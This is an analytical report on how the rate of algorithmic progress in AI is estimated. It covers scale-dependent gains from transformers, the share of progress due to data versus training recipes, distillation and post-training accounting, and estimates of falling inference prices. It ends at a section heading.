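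Both results are correct. An LSTM falls further behind any transformer as compute grows, even if no one improves transformers, and the 63% measures how fast this happens. Using a transformer built to Kaplan's rule as a third reference would give a rate that changes with scale. By the formula behind the table above, if compute grows 4.2× a year, the gain from rebalancing grows by roughly 70% a year between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, but hardly at all around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

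An old reference model, such as an LSTM, is suitable for describing how far the field has come since that model. It is a poor guide to how much next year's methods will add, because much of the measured growth comes from the switch away from LSTMs, which everyone has already made. To estimate future gains, an analyst should use the best current method as the reference. New methods can still bring gains over it that depend on scale, but an analyst can't infer those gains from a trend measured against LSTMs.

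The 0% figure depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models reduce compute 2× at every scale. That assumption is doubtful, because Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the same series of models would also improve against dense transformers, although more slowly than against LSTMs.

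A comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post that announced the paper, argues that many comparisons understate the gain from mixture-of-experts models because they give them the same amount of text as dense models. A mixture-of-experts model needs more text for each parameter it uses at a time. In the experiments the commenter cites, a model that used one-eighth of its experts had a 3× gain over a dense one, and a model that used one thirty-second had a 6× gain, but only when each model got the amount of text that suited it. The paper's 2× estimate is therefore probably too low for large models, which would mean that scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the total.

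### Is the eight-month figure an artifact?

Byrnes concludes from these experiments that the eight-month halving time "seems to be mostly a weird artifact" of the method behind it. In Byrnes's hypothetical, everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only adds compute. If the transformer's lead is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst using the method of Ho and colleagues would report a further tenfold gain from algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

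The earlier example shows how a fitted time trend could produce this result. Suppose all recent models are transformers with an exponent of 0.10, but the LSTMs in the sample pull the fitted exponent down to 0.08. As compute grows 4.1× a year, loss falls faster than an exponent of 0.08 can explain. Time is the only other variable in the fit, so the difference appears as progress of 42% a year, even though there was none.

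But a commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that the fit would produce this error, because the sample after 2018 contains many transformers of different sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones with equal compute, those comparisons should push the exponent up to 0.10 and the time trend down to zero. The commenter concedes that compute and time rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes replied that the method has odd properties that make its result easy to misunderstand, and that saying so doesn't accuse anyone of a mistake.

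Ho and colleagues compared their preferred formula with alternatives, three of which allowed for different kinds of change in the scaling exponents, including change over time. These three explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit, compared with about 91% for the preferred formula. The preferred formula's slight advantage is too small to rule out curves that became steeper.

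They also fitted only the models that weren't transformers, which removes the switch to transformers from the data. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time means that methods were getting worse. The estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence against Byrnes.

Calling the trend "mostly an artifact" therefore overstates the evidence. The experiments show that growth in compute could have created much of the trend without a stream of new inventions. They don't show that the fit actually failed to separate the effects of compute growth and new inventions, and nobody seems to have tested that by running the fitting procedure on simulated models with known exponents. Nobody disputes that later models are much better than earlier ones with the same compute. Byrnes agrees, and credits both better data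 and better algorithms.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core training method, other than the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate includes up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for changes they didn't test. Byrnes calls this a quick estimate by a non-expert, and the studies that Forethought cites would raise the mixture-of-experts figure.

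Anson Ho, the first author of the eight-month study, accepts much of the criticism. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that the experiments considerably strengthen the case for scale dependence, and that most existing estimates, including Ho's own, were misleading about where the gains came from. Gains that seemed to come from many inventions could have come from scaling up a few.

Ho doesn't regard the case as settled, though. The first version's rate of 2.23× a year is far below Ho's best guess of 10×, although Ho's figure also covers post-training and more recent models. Scale-dependent inventions need more compute to deliver larger gains, so they can't easily explain the recent gains in capability that came without much growth in training compute.

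### How far small experiments can reach

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". Over that range, a small error in an exponent changes the estimate a lot. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the transformer's lead grows 25-fold while the LSTM's compute rises by a factor of 100,000. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075, the lead would grow only 9-fold, and if it were 0.060, about 59-fold.

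Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, or about 2.0× to 3.2× per year over nine years. The range includes 22,000×, so the reconstruction is consistent with the eight-month figure, but also with a much slower rate.

Other studies give some support to the transformer's exponent. Porian and colleagues used the same tokenizer and slightly different text, and found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, but with a different tokenizer and dataset. The LSTM's exponent has much less support, because few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale.

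The choice of settings could also have affected the LSTM's result. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They can't rule out that other settings would have helped further, especially at larger sizes. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but not LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD clearly worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

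Better tuning would shrink the transformer's lead, but using passages of only 128 tokens for all the models probably makes the lead too small. As Ho and colleagues note, transformers may handle long passages better than recurrent networks do, so tests with more than 1,000 tokens could show a larger gain. Real language models in 2023 processed thousands of tokens at a time. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

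The study doesn't cover inventions from the past three years. A critic in the discussion of Byrnes's post counted more than 40 innovations in the field, compared with six that the removal experiments covered. The critic listed many that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have used, including finer-grained mixtures of experts, a compressed form of attention that saves memory, and the optimizer Muon, which the critic credits with a gain of about 2× on its own. One of the paper's authors replied that these innovations matter but fall outside its scope, because the paper aimed to explain an estimate whose data end in the first half of 2023.

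That is a fair defence of the paper, but it limits what anyone can conclude about current progress. The count of 40 doesn't measure efficiency either, since several of the listed items save memory or belong to post-training. Byrnes also noticed that in the first version, two scale-dependent changes account for almost all of the 22,000×, which leaves little room for the innovations that made long passages practical, some of which date from before 2023. Byrnes concluded that the accounting must contain some minor inaccuracies. The revised total leaves more room for these innovations.

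## Deciding whether data, distillation and post-training count

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same text, so any gain came from the designs or the training procedure. Most estimates lack this control. They count any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training text, help from stronger models and post-training.

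How much of the progress from data, distillation and post-training an estimate captures depends on how it measures performance. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI figures for GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. An analyst who looked only at pre-training loss would find almost no progress between the two models.

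Loss can fall for reasons other than better algorithms. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's own codebase, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. More compute, better methods or more code in the training data could each produce this faster decline.

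### Crossing training recipes with text collections

An experiment can separate the effects of data and methods by varying each independently, as Patel and Han did in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text collection and one published training recipe (the network design, optimizer, starting parameter values and learning-rate schedule). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered selection from the whole web.

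Patel and Han trained small models from scratch with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget and combination, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and were trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They based each compute-equivalent gain on the smallest budget with which a newer combination reached an older one's score.

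| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Annual factor | One standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× |
| Training recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

The total gains for text and recipes apply at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the 15× figure is a gain of 1.57× a year compounded over six years. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains on a logarithmic scale.

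The joint figure is much smaller than the product of the other two, which is 1.87× a year, or 44× in total. Patel and Han measured the joint figure directly by comparing the 2025 recipe on the 2025 text with the 2019 recipe on the 2019 text, so it is the gain for a developer who updated both.

This need not conflict with another of their results, that the two improvements hardly interact, because gains that add up in points at a fixed budget need not multiply when converted to compute. For that result, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fixed effects for each recipe and each collection, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores.

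A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model with only one of the improvements loses 5 points each time its compute falls tenfold. A 12× gain is then worth 5.4 points and a 3.7× gain 2.8 points, so a model with both improvements leads the old model by 8.2 points. It could match the old model with 44 times less compute if it also lost 5 points per tenfold cut, but with only 15 times less if it lost 7 points because its scores rise more steeply with compute. Noise in the scores may also have contributed to the gap.

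The results depend on the choice of benchmark, and the split between data and recipes could look quite different with a coding test or a loss measure. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's on the benchmarks but had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages.

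### Why the joint rate is below 3× a year

Patel and Han give several reasons why 1.57× is so far below the usual 3×. Their largest compute budget was about 400,000 times smaller than the one used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so their experiments were unlikely to capture the benefits of inventions that help mainly at large scale or with long passages. They also argue that better recipes helped mainly by making large training runs possible. For instance, some changes to OLMo-2's normalization matter more in large models, where training can easily become unstable.

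Patel and Han also used only one recipe and one text collection per year, and didn't claim that these were the best available. They kept the tokenizer fixed, which excluded any gain from better ones, and counted only training operations, which excluded changes that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. Most of the text collections were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The most important omissions are probably text written by AI models, text that companies pay experts to write, and material from new sources.

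Other biases could make the estimate too high. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so removing poor text helps it a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a large training run must repeat it dozens of times. At larger scale, the 12.0× gain from data could therefore shrink while the 3.7× gain from recipes grows. The experiment is good evidence about small models trained on public web text, but it can't set an upper or lower limit on progress at leading companies.

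### Is better data algorithmic?

A year before this experiment, Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience in the field that analysts should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 even though their designs and training setups are nearly the same. Millidge attributes almost all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks models are tested on. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

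Millidge compares this to an exam taken by two children, one who grew up in the jungle and one whose parents had drilled them for it since birth. The drilled child does better without being more talented or having seen the exact questions, but would do worse at jungle skills. Similarly, Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. On this account, some of the measured progress comes from tuning to the benchmarks and wouldn't lower the loss on ordinary web text.

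Spending on data somewhat supports the argument. Millidge put the annual revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at about $1 billion each, most of it probably from large AI developers. This spending shows that developers value data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and proposed a test: training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute. Patel and Han later ran much the same experiment at small scale. Their result fits Millidge's prediction, although they left out the synthetic text that Millidge considers very important.

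A rough breakdown by Byrnes gives similar proportions. Byrnes compared GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model built seven years later that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about a 600th of the training cost. Byrnes guessed that better data contributed 8× (1.35× a year) and better learning algorithms 5× (1.26× a year), with the rest coming from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit a known total, so they add little independent support.

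A commenter on Byrnes's post objects to separating data from algorithms, since better synthetic data comes from better algorithms. For example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, but nobody would credit its success to better data, because the algorithm produced those games. The commenter also argues that tasks written for reinforcement learning would be useless without the method that learns from them. If two inventions work only in combination, no experiment can determine which contributed more to the result.

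The objection holds for self-play and partly for filtering, which is a procedure anyone can write down and reuse. It is much weaker for solutions that doctors or mathematicians write for a fee, because a developer who learns the method still has to pay for the solutions. It also leaves out that when a stronger model writes the training text, the text depends on the compute that went into that model, however an analyst classifies it.

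The distinction also affects how long a trend can last. Patel and Han point out that filtering web text can yield only a finite amount of improvement. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers it quite plausible that data quality accounts for a large part of measured algorithmic gains. It argues that further improvements will be harder once the data surpass what human experts can produce, because developers would then have to create better examples from scratch instead of extracting them from people and existing software.

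### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student may train on text the teacher has written or, as in the original form of distillation, on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, which contain more information than the right answer alone. If an analyst counts only the student's compute, the teacher's contribution appears as algorithmic progress.

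Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* illustrates this with DistilBERT, a small version of Google's language model BERT. It reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

A full account has to include the compute for training the teacher and for running it while the student learns. Suppose training BERT, the teacher, takes 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT, the student, takes 3. For each token, running BERT takes about 2 operations for each of its 110 million parameters, while training DistilBERT takes about 6 for each of its 66 million. Running the teacher therefore takes about 56% as much compute as training the student, which adds about 1.7 units if the 3 units don't already include it.

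| Compute counted | Units per student | Apparent gain over BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3 | 33× |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 4.7 | 21× |
| The same, plus the teacher's training shared among 100 students | 5.7 | 18× |
| The same, shared among 10 students | 14.7 | 6.8× |
| The same, with one student | 104.7 | 0.96× |

Training BERT and then distilling it into one student takes more compute than training BERT alone, and the student is slightly worse. Distillation saves training compute only if the teacher already exists or several students share it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds in experiments that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a compute level that rises with the student's size. The paper generally recommends ordinary training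 when the teacher must also be trained and will serve only one student.

DistilBERT depends directly on the compute used to train its teacher, BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, built the student by copying every second layer of the trained BERT. When they started it from random values instead, its average score on the GLUE language tasks fell by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5 points separating DistilBERT (77.0) from BERT (79.5).

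The 33-fold figure has other problems. A proper compute-equivalent gain would compare DistilBERT with a BERT trained just long enough to score 77.0, which would take fewer than 100 units. The 3% may also be a mistake. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They gave no compute figure for BERT, but they did give one for RoBERTa, a later model that needed 1,024 similar chips for a day, or about 24,600 chip-hours. DistilBERT's total is 2.9% of RoBERTa's, so the 3% may come from a comparison with RoBERTa, which wasn't DistilBERT's teacher.

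In recent models, distillation seems to save less compute when the student has to be good at many things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines Qwen2.5 models that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of their training. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks.

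The student also can't be arbitrarily small. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72% for its teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 34%, though it reached 84% on MATH. So a student that nearly matches its teacher on one benchmark may be much worse on another.

Text written by a teacher model raises the same accounting problem. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI, which calls this an extreme case. Leaving out that compute would overstate phi-4's efficiency by at most about a third. Counting the compute used to train GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the text, could make a far larger difference, but analysts almost never include it.

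There is no agreed rule for what to include. The EU AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as training compute, while President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Epoch AI also leaves it out of its compute estimates, which most studies of recent models rely on. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for settling such questions. For efficiency estimates, what to include can depend on the estimate's purpose. An estimate of the compute a newcomer needs to match an existing model should leave out the teacher model's training if the newcomer has access to the teacher, but an estimate of the compute the whole field needed to reach a capability should include it.

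Distillation probably doesn't explain all the fast estimates. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. These exclusions can't be complete, because developers don't always disclose where their training text came from.

### Post-training and the cost of longer answers

Reasoning models made post-training too important to leave out of the estimates. OpenAI's first, o1, appeared in 2024 and was probably built from GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it on worked examples of reasoning and with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 50%, although this stage probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

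Byrnes lists reasoning among the changes that aren't really quantifiable as efficiency, but Ho and Berg estimated its effect in Epoch AI's 2025 *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×.

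Part of this gain comes from extra compute at inference. Ho and Berg tested this with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. They assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. About half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, remained when the newer model answered without extended reasoning. A 10× gain would therefore split into roughly 3× from the training and 3× from longer answers. Extended reasoning also made answers 10 to 20 times longer in tokens, so a developer who uses it to avoid a larger training run needs more compute for every question.

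Epoch AI describes the estimates as highly uncertain. The curve attributes improvements in pre-training among the GPT models to compute, so the estimated gain from reasoning may be too low. For very large gains, the comparison is hypothetical, because there isn't enough text to train an ordinary model that large. The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and there was little improvement on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken.

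The 10× is a single jump, so its effect on an estimated annual rate depends on how many years the data cover. If all other progress is 3× a year, an analyst with data from the two years around the arrival of reasoning models would find a rate of 3 × √10, or about 9.5×, a year. With ten years of data, the same jump would raise the rate only to 3.8×. This could partly explain why Scher's estimates differ from that of the eight-month study, whose data end before reasoning models appeared.

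Nobody has a reliable figure for steady progress in post-training. The main estimate Anson Ho knows of is 3× a year, from a safety policy in which Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. Multiplying it by 3× for pre-training would give 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess of 10×, but this is hardly independent evidence for his guess.

### Missing figures for reinforcement learning

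A better estimate would require companies to disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, which they rarely do. The undisclosed compute was small at first, since reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. But Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training then grew about 10× every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew 4× to 5× a year. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through that method alone, already took a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

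Let s be a model's reinforcement-learning compute as a fraction of its pre-training compute. If an analyst counts only pre-training, then

measured annual factor = true annual factor × (1 + s_new)/(1 + s_old)

where s_old belongs to the older model and s_new to one that matches it a year later. If s rises from 0 to 0.1 and the true factor is 3×, the analyst gets 3.3×. If s rises from 0.1 to 1, the analyst gets about 5.5×. Growth in uncounted compute thus appears as algorithmic progress. The distortion stops if s levels off, even if the compute figures remain too low, because the two brackets then cancel.

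The same omission may affect the observation that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, because some of the improvement could come from reinforcement-learning compute that nobody outside the companies can count. Dropping models with unknown compute doesn't solve the problem, because it removes many of the leading reasoning models from the sample.

### The rate under narrow and broad definitions

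| What counts as algorithmic | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the training recipe since 2018 or 2019 | about 1.24× to 1.3× | 32 to 39 months |
| The same, plus better selection of public web text | 1.57× | 18 months |
| Anything that lowers a new model's own training compute, including distillation and post-training | about 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |

The narrow rate combines Patel and Han's result for recipes with Byrnes's estimate of about 30% a year. It excludes the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Including them raises the rate to 2× to 2.5× a year for the largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. The broad rate is Anson Ho's best guess. Scher's results for a similarly broad definition are higher, at 16× to 60×.

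Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between 1.24× and 10×. The low figures come mainly from small models and public methods, while the high ones come from comparisons of models that companies released, which have problems with selection and missing compute.

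## Estimating inference efficiency from prices

The estimates so far concern the compute needed to train a model. Companies also reduce the compute needed to run trained models, but they rarely publish how many operations an answer takes. They do publish prices, which *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) uses to estimate that inference efficiency improves about 3× a year. The figures below come from the paper's March 2026 revision.

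The price of getting a set of questions answered is the product of four factors:

price = tokens used × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Only the first two factors concern the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues could observe prices and token counts but not the other factors, so most of their method is meant to remove the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

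### Pricing a test instead of a token

Sellers charge per token, and these prices can be misleading when newer models use more tokens. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 1 million to finish a test. Its successor costs $2 per million but reasons at length and needs 8 million. The price per token has fallen fivefold, yet the test now costs $16 instead of $10.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running whole tests. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks models' prices and scores, and used the lowest price offered for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used, which Epoch AI had recorded for GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest.

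The dataset includes a new point each time a model's price fell, so GPQA-Diamond has 138 points from 93 models. It excludes free offers and price increases. Most increases happened because a cheap host stopped offering an old model, which doesn't mean the model became less efficient to run. But including price cuts while excluding increases can only raise the measured rate of price decline.

### Holding the score fixed

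Newer models are usually better as well as more efficient, and better models tend to cost more. In this dataset the average cost of running GPQA-Diamond actually rose over time. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted

ln(price) = constant + b × ln(s/(1 − s)) − r × t

where s is the share of questions a model gets right and t is the date in years. The term with b captures how much more a better score costs at any one time. The rate r then shows how fast the price falls at a fixed score, and e^r is the annual factor. An r of 1.67, for example, means 5.3× a year. The transformation of s is the one that Mertens and colleagues used for MMLU-Pro.

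The researchers then narrowed the sample in two ways. They kept only the Pareto frontier, dropping any model if an earlier one had scored higher at a lower price. They also looked separately at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins, so competition should have little room to lower their prices further.

The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% intervals, before any adjustment for hardware. A factor below 1 means prices rose.

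| Models included | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32) |
| Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | too little data |
| All models | 3.8× (2.1 to 6.8) | 7.0× (3.7 to 13.2) | 1.6× (0.4 to 6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2× (0.6 to 2.4) | 2.7× (1.4 to 5.2) | too little data |

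The SWE-bench results settle nothing. The frontier sample has 13 data points, and its interval includes both rising prices and a 32-fold annual fall.

The familiar 3× comes from dividing the figure in the second row by the yearly improvement in hardware. The result depends heavily on the choice of row. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, which leaves no gain to attribute to algorithms after accounting for cheaper hardware.

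Gundlach and colleagues think the frontier falls faster because developers build many models for other aims, such as quick responses or skills the test doesn't cover. For example, a model that is excellent at writing code can look like poor value on science questions. That explanation is reasonable, but the way models enter the frontier sample also makes the trend steeper whenever efficiency varies a lot between developers, as with Scher's lines. The first models are included automatically, while later ones must beat earlier models on score or price.

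The regressions on all models also have an error in the other direction, because one benchmark is a noisy measure of ability and noise in s pulls the estimate of b towards zero. The fit then underestimates how much buyers pay for better scores, and so underestimates how fast the price of a fixed score falls. The true rate for open-weight models is probably between the second row and the fourth, but we can't tell where from these data.

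### Faster falls at higher scores

The regression assumes that prices fall at the same rate at every score. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA-Diamond score and fitted a line to the cheapest models in each. Prices fell 31× a year in the highest band and 1.7× in the lowest, so the pooled estimate of 5.3× is an average over very different rates.

One suggestion is that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may have helped high-scoring models more. Timing probably matters too. The first model to reach a high score is often large and expensive, and the first cheaper imitation brings a big price drop within months. By 2024, low-scoring models had already been through that stage. On AIME, a run costing $0.10 matched what a $1 run had achieved about three months earlier. If that tenfold drop repeated every three months, the price would fall 10,000× in a year,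 which is implausible.

Prices in the middle band, from 40% to 60%, dropped so suddenly that the researchers couldn't fit a good line to them. The researchers suspect that competition caused the drop, because open-weight models didn't show it.

### Why Epoch AI found falls of up to 900×

Earlier in 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had found much faster falls (*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*). They used each record score on six benchmarks as a threshold, tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that matched or beat it, and fitted a line to those prices. Prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. Others often round the range to 10× to 1,000×.

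One of the slower lines starts with GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted line falls 40× a year, but the two end points alone give about 27×.

The 900× comes from the level of GPT-4o on the same test, and that line has four models spread over seven months:

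| Model | Release | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

If Phi-4 is excluded, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash set the next records, and the same calculation gives about 150× a year. That is still very fast, but including this one small model raises the estimated rate sixfold.

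Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. They measured the price of running a whole test instead of the price per token, so newer models' longer answers raise the measured price. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss any steep price cuts in the first years of the technology. They also used almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because Cottier and colleagues had checked both. They excluded reasoning models, whose long answers make prices per token misleading. When they calculated the cost of running whole tests for six of their trends, it fell about as fast as token prices. In the trend with the largest difference, the cost of the test fell 200× a year and the token price fell 400×. They also found faster falls when they started later. Leaving out data from before January 2024 raised the median from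 50× to 200× a year.

The remaining differences are the number of models and how each study combined them. A line through four to nine record-setting models can be extremely steep, while a regression on dozens of models fits one rate to all score levels. The 31× in Gundlach and colleagues' top band suggests that they too would have reported much faster falls if they had treated each level separately.

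*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is more cautious than Epoch AI's earlier analysis. It calls that analysis less than ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and tuning to benchmarks. The newer paper estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to match that score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or 5× a year. Someone looking only at the price per token would have concluded that the cost had risen.

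### What counts as the cost of a right answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, defined the cost of a correct answer as

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs $0.02 and succeeds one time in five, a correct answer costs $0.10 on average. For each problem, the paper took the cheapest option available at the time, either a model or a human expert, and then averaged these costs over all the problems in a test. It used ten models available between May 2024 and February 2025.

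On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the cost halved every 2.6 months, or fell 24.5× a year. On the 2024 AIME, another mathematics test, it halved every 7.1 months, or fell 3.2× a year, even though the method and models were the same. On simple arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply with the first models and then levelled off.

Neither rate is a clean measure of efficiency. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve that falls towards a floor, and the halving times apply only to the part above the floor. The human expert's fee also strongly affects the rates. Suppose an expert charges $15 a problem and models cost almost nothing. If models solve 20% of the problems and the expert solves the rest, the average cost is about $12. If models later solve 80%, it is about $3. The measured cost has fallen fourfold because models can solve more problems, even if running them is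 no cheaper. This measure is useful for deciding whether to hire an expert, but it mixes new capabilities with the falling price of existing ones.

### A slower fall across the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used newer data and found much less progress. Its price index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and is built like those that statistical agencies use for computers, where quality changes as fast as price. It measures quality with a capability scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores. The price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7× (95% interval 1.1× to 2.4×). Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were better than older ones at a similar price. Models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper each year.

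Several differences help explain the gap from 5×. Zhu's index describes the whole market, while most other estimates follow the cheapest models. But even the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6× a year, and that of the cheapest above the 75th percentile fell 2.3×. The period also matters, because the central estimate puts the entire fall in 2025 and none in the first seven months of 2026.

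The index is also sensitive to technical choices. The central estimate ranged from 1.4× to 2.4×, depending on how Zhu allowed for errors in the capability scale and whether the analysis included six possibly contaminated benchmarks. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated distances between them, on which the index depends. In a subset of 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell about 7× a year, or about 22× when Zhu gave more weight to more heavily used models. Buyers may therefore have gained much more than the market-wide index implies, although the subset covers only one year and one marketplace.

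Zhu measured the price of tokens, and had too little data on completed tasks to show whether their price fell at all. A 2026 Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman, *The plunging price of thought*, measured the price of completed tasks. According to Zhu, the report tracked the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each performance level, and found that the price has fallen about 13× a year since 2023. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the report's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute that estimate.

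### Why the best models cost more to run

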